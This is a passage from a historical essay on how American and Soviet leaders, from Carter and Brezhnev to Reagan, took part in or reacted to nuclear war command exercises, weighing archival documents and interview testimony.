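By then Gerald Ford was president. He received a SIOP briefing, as his recent predecessors had, but there is no comparable evidence of how he reacted. General Ray Sitton, the director of the Joint Staff, told a White House aide in 1977 that Kissinger had shown "great interest" in SIOP matters, while "Nixon avoided them and Ford was hardly enthusiastic", according to a record of the conversation published by the National Security Archive (2024). Sitton was comparing them with Carter, whose interest pleased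 him, so he may have exaggerated the contrast, but his remark about Nixon fits the San Clemente meeting.

### Carter's first year

Carter had served in the Navy's nuclear submarine programme and wanted deep cuts in both superpowers' arsenals. According to a familiar story, he asked the Joint Chiefs before his inauguration whether a couple of hundred submarine missiles would be enough to deter the Soviet Union. He met the chiefs on 12 January 1977, and they showed him some of their charts on warning systems and the SIOP. The question would have been in character, but the story remains an anecdote, and the National Security Archive's account of the meeting does not include it.

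In another story, Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, ordered a surprise test of the helicopter evacuation from the White House and found it alarmingly slow. Documents support part of this. The *NSC Annual Report* (1977), a memorandum written by Brzezinski's staff that December and published by the Office of the Historian, described the emergency procedures they had inherited as "neglected, rusty, and out of date" and called an evacuation drill in March "unsatisfactory". A working group met about once a month to fix the problems, and on 9 July a drill to get the president's party to the airborne command post took 19 minutes. The memorandum does not name the person who ordered the drills, though Brzezinski had his military assistant, William Odom, join the review of emergency procedures that spring.

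On 31 March Brzezinski complained to Carter that most of the options produced under NSDM-242 were still "massive in both direct and collateral damage". With Carter's approval, he asked the secretary of defense, Harold Brown, how the United States would conduct a nuclear war after the first strikes. Brown and the Joint Chiefs were also developing a series of secret exercises called Ivory Item.

### Ivory Item

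Ivory Item simulated a missile attack conference, the emergency telephone call in which commanders would report an attack and the president would choose a response. An officer in the Pentagon called the roll, heard the warning report and talked the participants through the choices in the SIOP "decision handbook". Some rehearsals without Carter went badly. In one, Brown could not get all the chiefs and commanders onto the secure line, and in another, nobody connected Brzezinski until it was too late.

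Carter took part in an exercise on 6 October 1977 that began with Soviet missiles on their way to the United States. Briefing papers for the exercises listed three possible responses. One was a major attack, and another was a reduced version of it that would limit deaths and economic damage and leave the Soviet government intact to negotiate. The third remains secret. The briefers warned that the reduced version had two "major disadvantages", which are also still secret. The National Security Archive infers that the briefers preferred the larger attack.

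David Aaron, Brzezinski's deputy, recalled in 2024 that more than 20 people were on the line and that Carter asked how he could take advice from people he did not know. Odom's rough notes, written around the time of the exercise, record Carter's complaint that everyone's assistant was on the call, so Aaron's account is better supported than most recollections of this kind. A week later the deputy secretary of defense wrote that he had heard Carter was "generally pleased". He also reminded Carter that the planners had chosen this scenario to leave time for discussion. A real attack would give about 17 minutes' warning if it came from land-based missiles and little more than five if it came from submarines.

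No released document shows what Carter decided. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs ordered participants to destroy any tapes or transcripts because the president's comments were so sensitive. The National Security Archive thinks Carter probably ordered retaliation, but it cannot tell whether he did so before or after the simulated warheads landed. A former Pentagon official later said that in exercises Carter would say he had decided but tell nobody, except perhaps Brown, what the decision was, so that the military would not learn to anticipate him.

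The effect on procedure is much better documented. Carter found the handbook too complicated and asked for a "more succinct checklist". The staff limited the number of people on the line and simplified how they presented the three responses. On 28 November Carter went through the procedures again with his senior advisers, and wrote in his diary that it was "the first time that any president has done this, which is unbelievable". That may be too strong, since Burr thinks the exercise on Nixon's 1969 flight probably practised SIOP options, but Carter's preparation was certainly more sustained than Nixon's.

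In their December memorandum, Brzezinski's staff wrote that Carter's part in Ivory Item had brought changes to the SIOP based on presidential guidance "for the first time in history". Later in it, they acknowledged that nobody had yet directed any specific change to the attack options. The National Security Archive found no sign that Carter questioned the targets or the high levels of damage that planners demanded.

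Carter kept asking questions, and during a visit to the Pentagon's command centre in January 1978 he seemed not to have known about some weaknesses of the satellites that would detect a launch, according to Odom's *Items of Interest from the NMCC Visit* (1978). The Joint Staff then wrote two exercise scenarios in which the Soviets cut the satellites' links to the ground, one by sabotage and the other with missiles fired from a submarine in the Gulf of Mexico. It is unclear whether Carter played either one. Robert Rosenberg, who served on Carter's national security staff, recalled an exercise that "ground to a halt" once the planners playing the Soviet side had destroyed the American command centres.

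These documents show that Carter was curious about the system and wanted it to work. They contain nothing like Eisenhower's 1956 diary entry, and Carter left no published record of being horrified by Ivory Item.

### Continuity of government and Nine Lives

The review of emergency procedures also raised the question of who would govern if the president died. Odom (1980) recounts in *History of the Transformation of Our Strategic Doctrine* that he found responsibility for protecting the president's successors "tucked away" in the agency that managed federal buildings and supplies. Existing arrangements could keep a president alive in the airborne command post for about 72 hours, and Odom wanted to know what would happen after that. In June 1980 Carter signed PD-58, which called for ten small substitute White Houses around the country and a test of how few staff a president would need to run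 a war.

The Nine Lives exercises also began under Carter. In them, the government practised sending possible presidential successors and other key officials to secret locations during a crisis, so that an attack on Washington could not kill them all. The National Security Archive cites an April 1981 Joint Staff report on the planning for Ivy League 82, which later ran in parallel with Nine Lives. The report noted "developing Presidential interest" in the results of the 1980 exercise. Reagan was president by the time of the report, so the phrase is weak evidence of Carter's own involvement.

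### PD-59

On 25 July 1980 Carter signed *Presidential Directive/NSC-59* (PD-59), which replaced NSDM-242. The directive called for forces and plans that would let leaders pursue objectives chosen during the war (Carter, 1980). If the Soviet Union launched a nuclear attack, the United States was to respond first by striking mainly military forces and the centres that controlled them. Planners had to be able to draw up new attacks at short notice and keep a protected reserve for later. The underlying method, which officials called "look-shoot-look", was to find a target with satellites and other sensors, strike it, and then use the sensors to check the damage.

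Carter's advisers gave him several reasons to want smaller nuclear options. Brzezinski argued in 1979 that all-out war became more likely if it was the only kind of nuclear war the United States could fight. A Pentagon study had concluded that Soviet planners believed victory was possible, and Presidential Directive 59 was meant to convince them otherwise by threatening the Soviet army and command system. Relations had also worsened after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

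Odom also credited the drills, writing that the review of emergency procedures did at least as much as the formal studies to persuade Carter, Brzezinski and Brown that they needed more flexible targeting. The staff had found that the United States could probably carry out the SIOP options a president chose, but that a well-designed Soviet strike, even a limited one, could then cost him control of his forces and the government for an indefinite period. The 1977 memorandum gives Odom's claim some support, reporting that Carter was "increasingly aware" of the weaknesses in the idea of controlling escalation. But Odom had run much of the review and was writing a history for Brzezinski of their joint achievements, and he admitted that colleagues had kept him out of most of the targeting discussions in 1979. Ivory Item, as far as the records show, also confronted Carter with a massive surprise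 attack. According to a memorandum published by the Office of the Historian, Brzezinski had suggested exercises on limited conflicts, but there is no evidence that Carter took part in one. The drills may well have convinced him that the command system needed repair without showing him that a nuclear war could be kept limited.

### Deterrence or preparation for war

PD-59 leaked within weeks, which embarrassed the administration because Edmund Muskie, the secretary of state, learned of the directive from the newspapers. In public and to allies, Brown presented the directive as a way to strengthen deterrence. He told NATO ministers that Soviet leaders would hesitate if they knew that the United States could attack a wide range of targets, including their nuclear forces and their troops on the Chinese border. On this reading, the directive was consistent with Carter's aversion to nuclear weapons,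 because if Soviet generals thought they could win, taking that hope away would make war less likely. Brown could also support it while doubting that a nuclear war would stay limited.

Critics thought the directive made war easier to start. Herbert Scoville, a former government official, worried that less fearsome options would weaken the inhibition against using nuclear weapons. Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists asked who would be left to end the war if the United States had destroyed the Soviet command centres. Papers released later and collected in the National Security Archive's *Jimmy Carter's Controversial Nuclear Targeting Directive PD-59 Declassified* (2012) support their concern. Odom imagined a nuclear war lasting days or weeks, with periods of "panic and confusion" between strikes. He praised Brown for "chasing" enemy troops in Eastern Europe and Korea with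 strategic weapons during an exercise. Brown also insisted on including plans to launch missiles on warning of an attack, although Odom and a colleague considered this "operationally a very dangerous thing".

The two readings overlap, since a threat to keep fighting deters only if the forces can carry it out. For Carter himself, the evidence favours the deterrence reading. The detailed picture of a long nuclear war comes from Odom's memoranda, and Carter's spending did not match it. When Brzezinski asked him to add $40 million for civil defence, which a country expecting to fight such a war would need, he approved $10 million. Odom complained in December 1980 that the new directives were still "essentially a paper policy" with little effect on budgets or operations. In PD-59, Carter sought to deny the Soviet Union its war aims and inflict unacceptable losses on it. Reagan's *Nuclear Weapons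 Employment Policy*, which replaced PD-59 in October 1981, went further and declared that the United States and its allies "must prevail".

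## Brezhnev and other Soviet leaders in nuclear exercises

In 1972, the Soviet General Staff showed Brezhnev an exercise in which the Soviet Union was almost destroyed. General Danilevich, one of the staff's planners, said the exercise terrified Brezhnev. He described it to John Hines, a former American army officer trained as a Soviet specialist, in interviews between 1990 and 1994. Almost everything known about the exercise comes from those interviews.

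### The exercise of 1972

Danilevich gave Hines and colleagues his fullest account on tape on 21 September 1992. He said that in the early 1970s the General Staff held three exercises on the consequences of a nuclear war that began with an American first strike. Brezhnev attended the last of them, in 1972, with Prime Minister Alexei Kosygin, Defence Minister Marshal Andrei Grechko and several other members of the government.

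The officers began with the results of their computer models. In the scenario, the United States fired 70 per cent of its strategic arsenal and the Soviet Union retaliated. The retaliation fell mostly on cities because the planners assumed the American missiles would already have left their silos. The American strike killed 80 million Soviet citizens, roughly a third of the population, and destroyed 85 per cent of the country's industrial capacity. It cut the armed forces to a thousandth of their previous strength. Radiation in the European part of the country reached 3,000 roentgens, several times a fatal dose. The staff expected the retaliation to do even more harm to the United States. Danilevich recalled that Brezhnev and Kosygin were "visibly terrified".

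The death toll was close to the 90 million that Nixon's staff had estimated in 1969.

The exercise included three scheduled launches of intercontinental missiles with dummy warheads, and Brezhnev was to press the launch button. Grechko stood next to him, and Danilevich stood next to Grechko. Brezhnev turned pale and his hand trembled. Several times he asked Grechko to assure him that nothing would happen in the real world: "Andrei Antonovich, are you sure this is just an exercise?"

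The question was sensible because real missiles were about to be launched. Brezhnev may have feared a mistake, or how the Americans would interpret the launches, as well as nuclear war itself. The script called for retaliation, so his only choice was whether to go through with it, and Danilevich never says outright that he did.

The button was probably a prop. In another interview, Danilevich said that the Soviet Union later created a briefcase with launch codes for its leader, like the American one, and that before then it had essentially no special procedure. Brezhnev was therefore rehearsing ordering a nuclear strike, but probably not with the equipment or procedure he would have used in a war.

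### Danilevich's other versions

Danilevich had already told Hines about Brezhnev's trembling on 18 December 1990, when Hines took notes instead of recording him. According to the notes, Brezhnev became nervous and agitated in exercises at the thought of nuclear weapons, and trembled whenever he had to make an exercise decision about using them. The notes include nothing about a button, dummy warheads or Grechko's reassurances.

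The claim that Brezhnev habitually trembled at exercises is hard to square with what Danilevich said later. Three days after the taped account of 1992, he told Hines that the political leadership had taken part in one exercise, in 1972, and "not even once" since. Brezhnev could have trembled at earlier exercises, but Danilevich did not describe any. More likely, either Danilevich or Hines, in his notes, turned one memorable scene into a general statement. The taped version deserves more weight because it preserves Danilevich's own words and describes a particular event. The notes still show that he was telling some form of the story nearly two years before the taping.

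He described the exercise again on 13 December 1992, in an interview that survives only as a paraphrased summary. He named Nikolai Podgorny, the formal head of state, instead of Kosygin. In this account, the American attack destroyed all the ground forces, the whole navy, all the non-strategic aircraft and 80 per cent of the strategic bombers, and radiation ranged from 400 to 3,000 roentgens. The summary omits the 80 million deaths and the button. The two accounts do not necessarily contradict each other, as Kosygin and Podgorny could both have been there, and "a thousandth" may have been Danilevich's shorthand for near-total loss. But he evidently remembered the scale of the disaster better than the figures. Brezhnev's question also appears in more than one English version. Burr and Savranskaya give it as "this is definitely an exercise?"

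### Danilevich as a witness

Danilevich joined the General Staff in the early 1960s, stayed until the end of 1989, and directed the officers who wrote its secret three-volume manual on strategy. Hines (1995), in *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*, reported that other Soviet generals considered him perhaps the most credible authority on how the staff's thinking had developed. He did not always give a more dramatic account than others did. For example, he denied that there had been a war scare in the General Staff in 1983.

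Danilevich complained that Soviet politicians had conceded too much in arms negotiations and taken no interest in the planners' work, and a story about a leader too frightened to press a button fits that complaint. He had also become close to Hines, who called him a "very important collaborator" and visited him at home in December 1994, six months before Danilevich died. Their friendship probably made Danilevich more candid, but it could also have encouraged him to embellish a good story.

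Hines tried to guard against these problems by putting the same questions to different officials and interviewing them separately where he could. He could not check their answers against documents, because the Russian archives remained practically closed for the years after 1963. Brezhnev, Kosygin, Podgorny and Grechko had all died before he began.

The scene with the button has no known independent confirmation. Two of Hines's other interviewees, the military analyst Vitalii Tsygichko and General Gelii Batenin, discussed Soviet nuclear planning with him at length and did not mention it, although neither is known to have been present. Later retellings are based on Danilevich's account.

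Tsygichko supports part of the background. He told Hines and colleagues that in 1971 and 1972 the General Staff studied how a global nuclear war would affect the climate and spread contamination. It found serious consequences for the whole northern hemisphere and reported them to the defence ministry and the Communist Party's Central Committee. But Tsygichko did much of his analysis in those years under Danilevich's guidance, so the two men are not fully independent sources. The evidence is good enough to accept that the exercise badly shook Brezhnev, but not to confirm the exact words or casualty figures.

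### The suppressed summary and the softer models

Danilevich wrote the summary of the 1972 study himself. He said his superiors never published it because they thought it would damage morale and resolve, and that they suppressed the other results too.

The analysts then added coefficients to the models that reduced the expected damage. One accounted for the share of American warheads assumed to fail to explode, and another for the share assumed to miss. A third lowered the proportion of ground bursts, which throw up radioactive earth and so produce far more fallout than explosions in the air. Danilevich did not give the values, but reductions like these compound. For example, if one warhead in ten fails and two in ten of the rest miss, only 72 per cent explode on target (0.9 × 0.8), and the fallout shrinks further if fewer of those explode at the surface.

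Danilevich objected that the new coefficients were meant to make nuclear war look "more palatable", and he believed they sustained a willingness to fight one until the early or middle 1980s. Some of the changes could be seen as realistic, since warheads do fail and American planners made similar allowances.

In 1972 and 1973 Tsygichko's institute modelled a nuclear war in Europe. It found that even the basic Soviet plan to hit every NATO airfield would produce fallout that the prevailing winds would carry east, over Soviet allies and the Soviet Union itself. His team also looked for a level of nuclear use that would let an army group keep fighting. They started with each side firing 20 per cent of its available weapons and worked down to 2 per cent. Even at 2 per cent, all movement stopped for two days. The General Staff spent six months checking the model and confirmed it. In 1973 its chief,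 Marshal Viktor Kulikov, ordered Tsygichko to change his conclusions or retire. Tsygichko refused and kept his post, but the General Staff classified the findings so highly that few people could read them.

As a result, exercise maps kept showing fallout in neat, balloon-shaped areas that commanders could drive around. Officers who trained with these maps year after year came to believe they could manage a nuclear battlefield, and the analysts who knew this was wrong could not tell them.

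Danilevich stressed morale as the reason for the secrecy, while Tsygichko thought that senior generals understood the results but could not admit them. Official ideology held that socialism could win even a nuclear war, and admitting otherwise would have threatened military budgets, arms factories and thousands of officers' jobs. Tsygichko's account better explains why the staff spent six months making sure the findings were right before hiding them. Both motives could have played a part.

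### Did the exercise push planners toward striking first?

Danilevich said that after the "terrible picture" of 1972, planners raised the share of weapons to be used in a first strike and planned to strike first, "because the first to strike would be the one to win". The model had shown the damage the Soviet Union would suffer if it waited for 70 per cent of the American arsenal to arrive. American missiles destroyed in their silos could not do that damage, so the planners had a reason to attack as soon as war seemed certain.

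The wish to strike first long predated the exercise. Danilevich explained that the early Soviet missiles were kept empty and needed five or six hours of fuelling, plus two or three more to attach the warheads. They would never have survived an attack long enough to retaliate, so the goal in the 1960s was to delay as long as possible but "not to be late". By about 1970 the Soviet Union had missiles that it could fire within minutes. In his interview of 13 December 1992, Danilevich described 1970 to 1975 as the period when retaliation became a realistic alternative to striking first.

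This is nearly the reverse of what he had said in September. He may have meant that some officers rewrote the first-strike plan after 1972 while others worked on retaliation, but he did not say so. He also insisted that nobody in the leadership had ever discussed a first strike in practical terms. Part of the confusion is that Soviet officers often used "first strike" to mean pre-emption, an attack on an enemy already preparing to launch, which they distinguished from starting a nuclear war unprovoked. Even so, Danilevich's claim that the exercise moved planning toward striking first does not fit well with the rest of his testimony.

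The preference for pre-emption did not last. Danilevich dated the end of the pre-emptive option to the late 1970s in one interview and to the years after 1985 in another, while Burr and Savranskaya report that Brezhnev renounced it in 1980. Danilevich attributed the change to the size of the arsenals. Once each side had some 12,000 warheads, even a very successful first strike would leave the other side with a tenth of its warheads, enough to destroy the attacker.

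### Brezhnev leaves the planning to others

According to the 1990 notes, Brezhnev disliked thinking about military questions so much that he handed military decisions, including what forces the country needed, to his defence ministers, first Grechko and then, from 1976, Dmitri Ustinov. Tsygichko agreed that the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, left such matters to the ministry.

In their last interview, in 1994, Danilevich linked this neglect to the exercise. After "that experience", he said, the political leaders never really asked what the planners were doing, and this did not change under Brezhnev's successors. He supposed they would have sought the planners' advice only in a real emergency. If he was right, the fright left Brezhnev knowing less about the plan than he might otherwise have known, and did not lead him to demand a safer plan or tighter control.

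Brezhnev's passivity has other explanations. His health was failing from the early 1970s, and after a massive stroke in January 1976 he was largely inactive. Burr and Savranskaya also describe how the missile industry, which had its own reasons to keep production going, came to fill the gap in leadership. The exercise may have discouraged Brezhnev from taking part in nuclear planning, but illness and the power of the arms makers would have kept him out of it anyway.

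How completely the leaders withdrew from the exercises is also uncertain. In one interview Danilevich described later exercises at the command centre with the defence minister and three other men at the controls. A colonel kept a telephone line open to the head of state so that he could be offered options. Danilevich did not say whether the head of state himself was on the line or someone was playing him.

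Danilevich, who had watched a leader recoil from a scripted exercise, thought the leaders' absence mattered. He had heard that American presidents took a very active part in such exercises, which was true of Carter but of few others. He also remembered an American wargame about a crisis over Iran, in which former senior officials played the United States and made real choices instead of following a script. If someone had forced the Soviet leaders of the time to play one side of it, he said, "it would probably have been a big step forward".

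The staff could not be sure what any leader would do in a war. Danilevich suspected that, despite the official threat of all-out retaliation, the leaders would have stopped to think first. When Hines asked him about the strategic balance, he said that calculations of mutual destruction could fail in practice because "you might not find the man who will press that button". He did not mention Brezhnev there, but what he had seen himself gave him reason for doubt.

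### The exercise and arms limitation

In the same year, Brezhnev made his most important agreements to limit nuclear arms. On 26 May 1972 he and Nixon signed SALT I, the first results of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which froze the number of long-range missile launchers and restricted missile defences. His fear at the button during the exercise may have influenced his decision to sign, but the timing alone does not show that it did.

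The dates do not support much of a connection. The talks began in November 1969, so the exercise cannot have started them. Danilevich gave the year of the exercise but not the month, so it may have come too late to affect the May agreement. If it came earlier that year, it could at most have made Brezhnev readier to settle in the final stage of the bargaining, and no document shows that it did.

Brezhnev had other reasons to negotiate. On strategic questions he relied heavily on Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, who supported arms control and opposed spending heavily on missile defence. The exercise may have terrified Kosygin, but he already opposed pre-emption. A Soviet witness quoted by Burr and Savranskaya recalled that he "very categorically" forbade officials even to discuss it, and their account places his opposition in the 1960s.

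Danilevich never attributed SALT to the exercise. He said that the military had strongly opposed the decisions at the strategic arms talks, since Soviet concessions outweighed the benefits, but had accepted them because refusing would not have solved the underlying problem of mutual destruction. He also said that serious missile building resumed in 1975–76, to get ahead of the United States, and that nobody deciding on new forces considered what would happen if the weapons were used. The arms programme three years after the exercise shows little sign that it had made Brezhnev more cautious.

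### Khrushchev, Castro and Gorbachev

Brezhnev's predecessor, Nikita Khrushchev, is also said to have been horrified by his first nuclear briefing. The story is usually traced to Mohamed Heikal, an Egyptian journalist who knew him. Khrushchev reportedly said that when he became party leader in 1953 and learned the facts about nuclear weapons, he could not sleep for several days, until he convinced himself that they could never be used. He was recalling this some years later, and Heikal was not at the briefing, so the account is better evidence of how Khrushchev wanted others to see him than of what he felt in 1953.

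Danilevich remembered Khrushchev very differently. He said that under Brezhnev there was already "a fear and an understanding" of nuclear war, but that under Khrushchev it was entirely possible that the leadership would have pushed the button. Danilevich was serving with Soviet forces abroad during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and he and his colleagues were sure that war would begin within 24 hours. However, he joined the General Staff only about a year before Khrushchev fell from power, so much of what he said about Khrushchev must have been hearsay or a judgement from a distance. Both accounts can be true, since Khrushchev could have lost sleep over nuclear weapons and still threatened to use them, especially if he was confident that no one would call his bluff.

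The clearest change of mind in the interviews is that of a foreign leader, Fidel Castro. Danilevich said that in the early 1980s Castro pressed Moscow to take a harder line against the United States, including possible nuclear strikes. By his account, the General Staff explained to Castro what the environmental effects of a Soviet strike on the United States would be for Cuba, and this changed his position "considerably". The briefing may have worked because it dealt with Castro's own country. But Danilevich gave no date, did not say who briefed Castro and did not claim to have been present, so the story needs a Cuban or Soviet document to support it.

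Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, reportedly refused to press the nuclear button even in training. This story too is a later recollection, with no known record from the time. Danilevich gave only indirect evidence about it, saying that Gorbachev, unlike Khrushchev and Brezhnev, took no part in any exercise at the command centre. If the refusal happened, it was therefore probably at a private demonstration of the launch equipment. Danilevich did remember Gorbachev coming to an exercise in Minsk in 1985 or 1986, where Gorbachev read out a prepared speech and left without watching. Danilevich disliked Gorbachev's policies and thought him incompetent in military matters, which may have biased this description. But he had less reason to be wrong about Gorbachev's attendance, since he said he was at all the strategic exercises of those years himself.

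If Danilevich was right, Gorbachev, who did more than any other Soviet leader to reduce nuclear weapons, had the least experience of rehearsing their use. He did not need a frightening exercise to want fewer of them. Batenin told Hines and colleagues that Gorbachev had a copy of Danilevich's three-volume manual on strategy but never read it. In December 1987 Gorbachev signed the treaty that eliminated the SS-20, the missile that had made the manual's strategy possible.

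## Reagan and the Ivy League 82 exercise

Ronald Reagan, who signed that treaty with Gorbachev, had watched part of the first day of Ivy League 82, a full-scale nuclear command post exercise, and telephoned the players on the last day. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ran the exercise from 1 to 5 March 1982. Reagan did not play in it. William Rogers, a former secretary of state, played the president, and Richard Helms, a former director of central intelligence, played the vice president. Documents from the time record where Reagan was, often to the minute, but contain almost nothing about what he thought.

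### The short briefings of 1981

Reagan learned the nuclear procedures in pieces. Just before his inauguration, General David Jones, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, talked to him about American nuclear forces and how they fitted into the SIOP. Major John Kline, a Marine and White House military aide, outlined the White House emergency plans and how Reagan would communicate during an attack. The National Security Archive suggests that the attempt on Reagan's life that spring and his recovery may have delayed anything further.

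On 15 November Reagan flew back from Texas aboard the airborne command post, where General Philip Gast of the Joint Staff explained the military command system. The next day Kline told him more about the "football". On the 17th Reagan went to the Pentagon's command centre, where Jones briefed him on strategic forces. Jones also took him through a simulated missile attack conference, the emergency call that Carter had rehearsed in Ivory Item. This is the closest Reagan is known to have come to making a simulated nuclear decision. It is unclear whether he chose a response or was only told how he would choose one.

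### The briefings of February 1982

Some of Reagan's aides thought he still knew too little. The most insistent was Thomas Reed, a former secretary of the Air Force who had known Reagan for years and had joined the White House staff to work on nuclear matters. On 4 February 1982, Reed told Michael Deaver, the deputy chief of staff, that the president had never had full briefings on the SIOP, the RISOP or the plan for evacuating him from the White House (Reed 1982, *President's Participation in March 1-5 Exercises*). Reed called the briefings "absolutely essential" for the country's safety and Reagan's own, and said they would help Reagan understand the March exercise better. The head of the White House Military Office had suggested an hour on Saturday 27 February and another on the Sunday, but Reed wrote that the briefers could cover everything in one hour if necessary.

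William Clark, the new national security adviser, heard a similar briefing at the Pentagon on 19 February and liked it enough to request a one-hour version for the president. Clark sent the Pentagon an outline in which Reed, as "stage manager", would introduce the military briefers and sum up. Reed would begin with ways a nuclear war might start. The Soviet Union might escalate from an armed clash in Poland, in Cuba or at sea, or from a larger conventional war. It might also strike "out of the blue" because its leaders thought time was against them. Reagan would then hear that without civil defence a massive attack could kill 80 million Americans. Danilevich remembered the same figure for Soviet deaths in Brezhnev's 1972 exercise.

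Other briefers would describe to Reagan the list of Soviet targets, with the political and military leadership at the top, and the attacks he could order immediately with the forces on alert. Smaller attacks required time to prepare the forces. The outline also included choices that did not exist in practice, such as sparing particular cities.

The National Security Archive points out that the outline does not show whether anyone described what the weapons would do. It suspects that any damage estimates Reagan heard were too low, because American target planners counted blast and largely ignored fire.

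*The Daily Diary of President Ronald Reagan* (1982), the White House's official log of his movements, records that he attended a "special briefing" on 26 February from 2:11 to 3:23 p.m. Censors removed the subject, but this was very probably the SIOP briefing, which would then have run longer than its allotted hour. Immediately afterwards, Reagan met his pollster, Richard Wirthlin, to review public opinion.

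In his 2004 memoir *At the Abyss*, Reed described a further session on Saturday 27 February. Reagan learned how he would receive information in a nuclear crisis, how his staff would protect him and how he would send orders to the forces. The briefers also covered how a war might begin, how much time he would have, and which forces he could use or hold back. Reed wrote that the president "absorbed the discussions well" and that his questions showed he was "working to understand the incredible consequences of a nuclear exchange".

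The official log lists no such meeting. The National Security Archive, which quotes Reed's description, says the session may have taken place without being recorded. Alternatively, Reed may have misdated the Friday briefing. His own memorandum proposed Saturday as one of two possible days, and several of the topics he remembered also appear in the outline for the SIOP briefing. The discrepancy matters mainly as a reason to be careful with the other details Reed gave of that week, most of which have no second source.

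### How the planners built the exercise

*Exercise IVY LEAGUE 82* (1981), a Joint Chiefs of Staff paper from May of that year, set out the scenario. The Soviet Union and its allies would attack around the world, and both sides would use nuclear weapons on a limited scale. A nuclear strike on North America would follow, and the United States would respond with the SIOP. The planners listed seventeen objectives, nearly all about procedures and equipment and none about whether the president could have prevented the strike. They wanted to know, for example, whether commanders could still communicate if satellites failed and an enemy jammed important links or inserted false messages.

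*Exercise IVY LEAGUE* (1981), by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, describes the background to the exercise, which the planners had filled in by August. When play began, the United States would already have been mobilising for 34 days and reinforcing Europe for 25, with fighting under way in Europe and at sea. At home there would be civil disturbances, and some people would have started leaving the cities without waiting for orders. The planners ran the exercise in real time, without breaks, so that officials would have only as long to act as they would in a war.

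Several other exercises used the same scenario, according to a briefing sheet by the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In Nine Lives 4, part of a series on presidential successors that began under Carter, teams tried to run the government from the secret locations. The Federal Emergency Management Agency's Rex 82 Alpha tested whether the rest of the government could keep functioning. Ministers took part in Canada's own exercise, Bold Step 82. Some of the American players probably worked in an underground bunker. Their instructions recommended short sleeves and told them to bring their own towels and shower clogs.

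Rogers accepted the part of president in early February. In his letter of thanks (reproduced with North (1982), in *Presidential Letter to William P Rogers on Exercise Participation*), Reagan told him that the role called for a "trusted" and knowledgeable person "not directly associated with this Administration". The only reason he gave there was "the nature of the exercises". One advantage of using an outsider was that his decisions would not reveal how Reagan would act in a real war. Carter had avoided revealing his own intentions by keeping his exercise decisions to himself.

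In the Department of Defense's *Exercise IVY LEAGUE* (1982), General Richard Stilwell, a retired officer working under Weinberger, wrote that the participation of the president and vice president was "not essential to the conduct of the exercise" but would add "emphasis and realism" and teach them about their roles in a crisis. On 8 February Frank Carlucci, the deputy secretary of defense, invited Reagan to observe the SIOP decision from 6:45 to 7:15 p.m. on Thursday 4 March.

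Carlucci apparently did not know that the White House had already chosen 1 March for Reagan's visit. According to Reagan's *Diary Entry* (1982) for 4 March, the president was in Los Angeles that day, where he met a businessman about his government task forces and spoke at a rally for his plan to give the states more responsibilities. He was therefore across the country during the half hour that the whole exercise had been leading up to.

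Carlucci's invitation also shows how closely the planners had scripted the war. More than three weeks in advance, he could tell the president to the quarter hour when the SIOP decision would come, and nothing Rogers did in the first three days could have avoided that decision.

### What happened on 1 March

Some senior officials had prepared for the exercise on the Saturday before it began. Jones (1981), in *Exercise IVY LEAGUE 82*, had invited them to Petite League, a three-hour Pentagon seminar on nuclear decisions during rising tension and then general war. Reagan was not on Jones's list of suggested invitees.

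On Monday 1 March, at 2:58 in the afternoon, Reagan posed for a photograph with Rogers in the White House library. Rogers was to play the president in the exercise that week, but the White House log lists him only as a partner in a Washington law firm and the national coordinator of Afghanistan Day, a commemoration planned for later that month. At 3:19 Reagan went to the White House theatre for a "special briefing", which moved to the Situation Room at 4:08 and ended at 4:29. He returned to the Situation Room for a second special briefing from 7:01 to 7:31.

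These sessions totaled an hour and forty minutes. The log does not give their subject, but according to both Reed's memorandum and North's, Reagan was to observe the exercise in the Situation Room that day. Rogers was to hold his simulated National Security Council meetings in the same room.

Reagan may also have seen one of the earlier nuclear decisions. Stilwell had told Weinberger that he would probably receive a briefing on the evening of 1 March about a "selective release", which meant permission to use a limited number of nuclear weapons outside the SIOP. Reagan spent half an hour in the Situation Room that evening, which fits the timing. The log does not show what he saw, and even if he watched Rogers make that decision, he had no power to decide anything in the exercise.

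### The war in the *Wall Street Journal*

The fullest public account of the scenario appeared on 26 March in a *Wall Street Journal* article by John Fialka, who attributed his information to "high government officials". In his version, enemy forces attacked American troops in South Korea, Southwest Asia and Europe. The Soviets used chemical weapons against American forces and a nuclear weapon against a ship in the Atlantic. Rogers answered the chemical attack with tactical nuclear weapons, which are short-range weapons meant for use against forces in the field. The hotline to Moscow then failed.

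On the fourth day the Soviet Union attacked with 5,000 megatons, fifty times the explosive power aimed at Moscow in the war Eisenhower had heard about in 1958. Part of the attack was a "decapitation strike", meant to destroy the leadership in Washington before it could respond. The strike killed Rogers in the White House. Helms, now president and supposedly aboard the airborne command post, ordered a SIOP attack on the Soviet Union. Thomas Allen, a writer on wargames, later wrote that players applauded when Helms gave the order, but he did not identify a source.

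Official papers support the outline of this account. The Joint Chiefs had planned for limited nuclear use, then an attack on North America, then a SIOP reply. Rogers's schedule for 4 March, in the CIA's papers, lists updates in the Situation Room, two sessions with ambassadors, lunch in the White House mess and a half-hour conference call with his possible successors. His National Security Council was to meet from six to seven in the evening. The SIOP decision that Carlucci wanted Reagan to watch would have begun fifteen minutes before that meeting ended, which fits a scenario in which the president dies at the White House. But the released papers do not confirm the 5,000 megatons, the chemical attack or which side used nuclear weapons first. According to the National Security Archive, the government still keeps the scenario secret.

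### What the CIA's players thought of it

The CIA sent officers to both Ivy League and Nine Lives, and several wrote critiques afterwards. Gates (1982), in *DDI Participation in NINE LIVES IV and IVY LEAGUE 82 Exercises*, forwarded them to the agency's executive director, John McMahon, who had already written one himself. McMahon praised the scenario for Petite League as extremely authentic, "in fact disturbingly so", because it drew on so much current intelligence. But he complained that the planners had brought in the CIA and the State Department too late, and that reports on the fighting covered only military events, leaving out the political and civilian sides of a war in Europe. He also objected that the president received facts without any assessment of what they meant.

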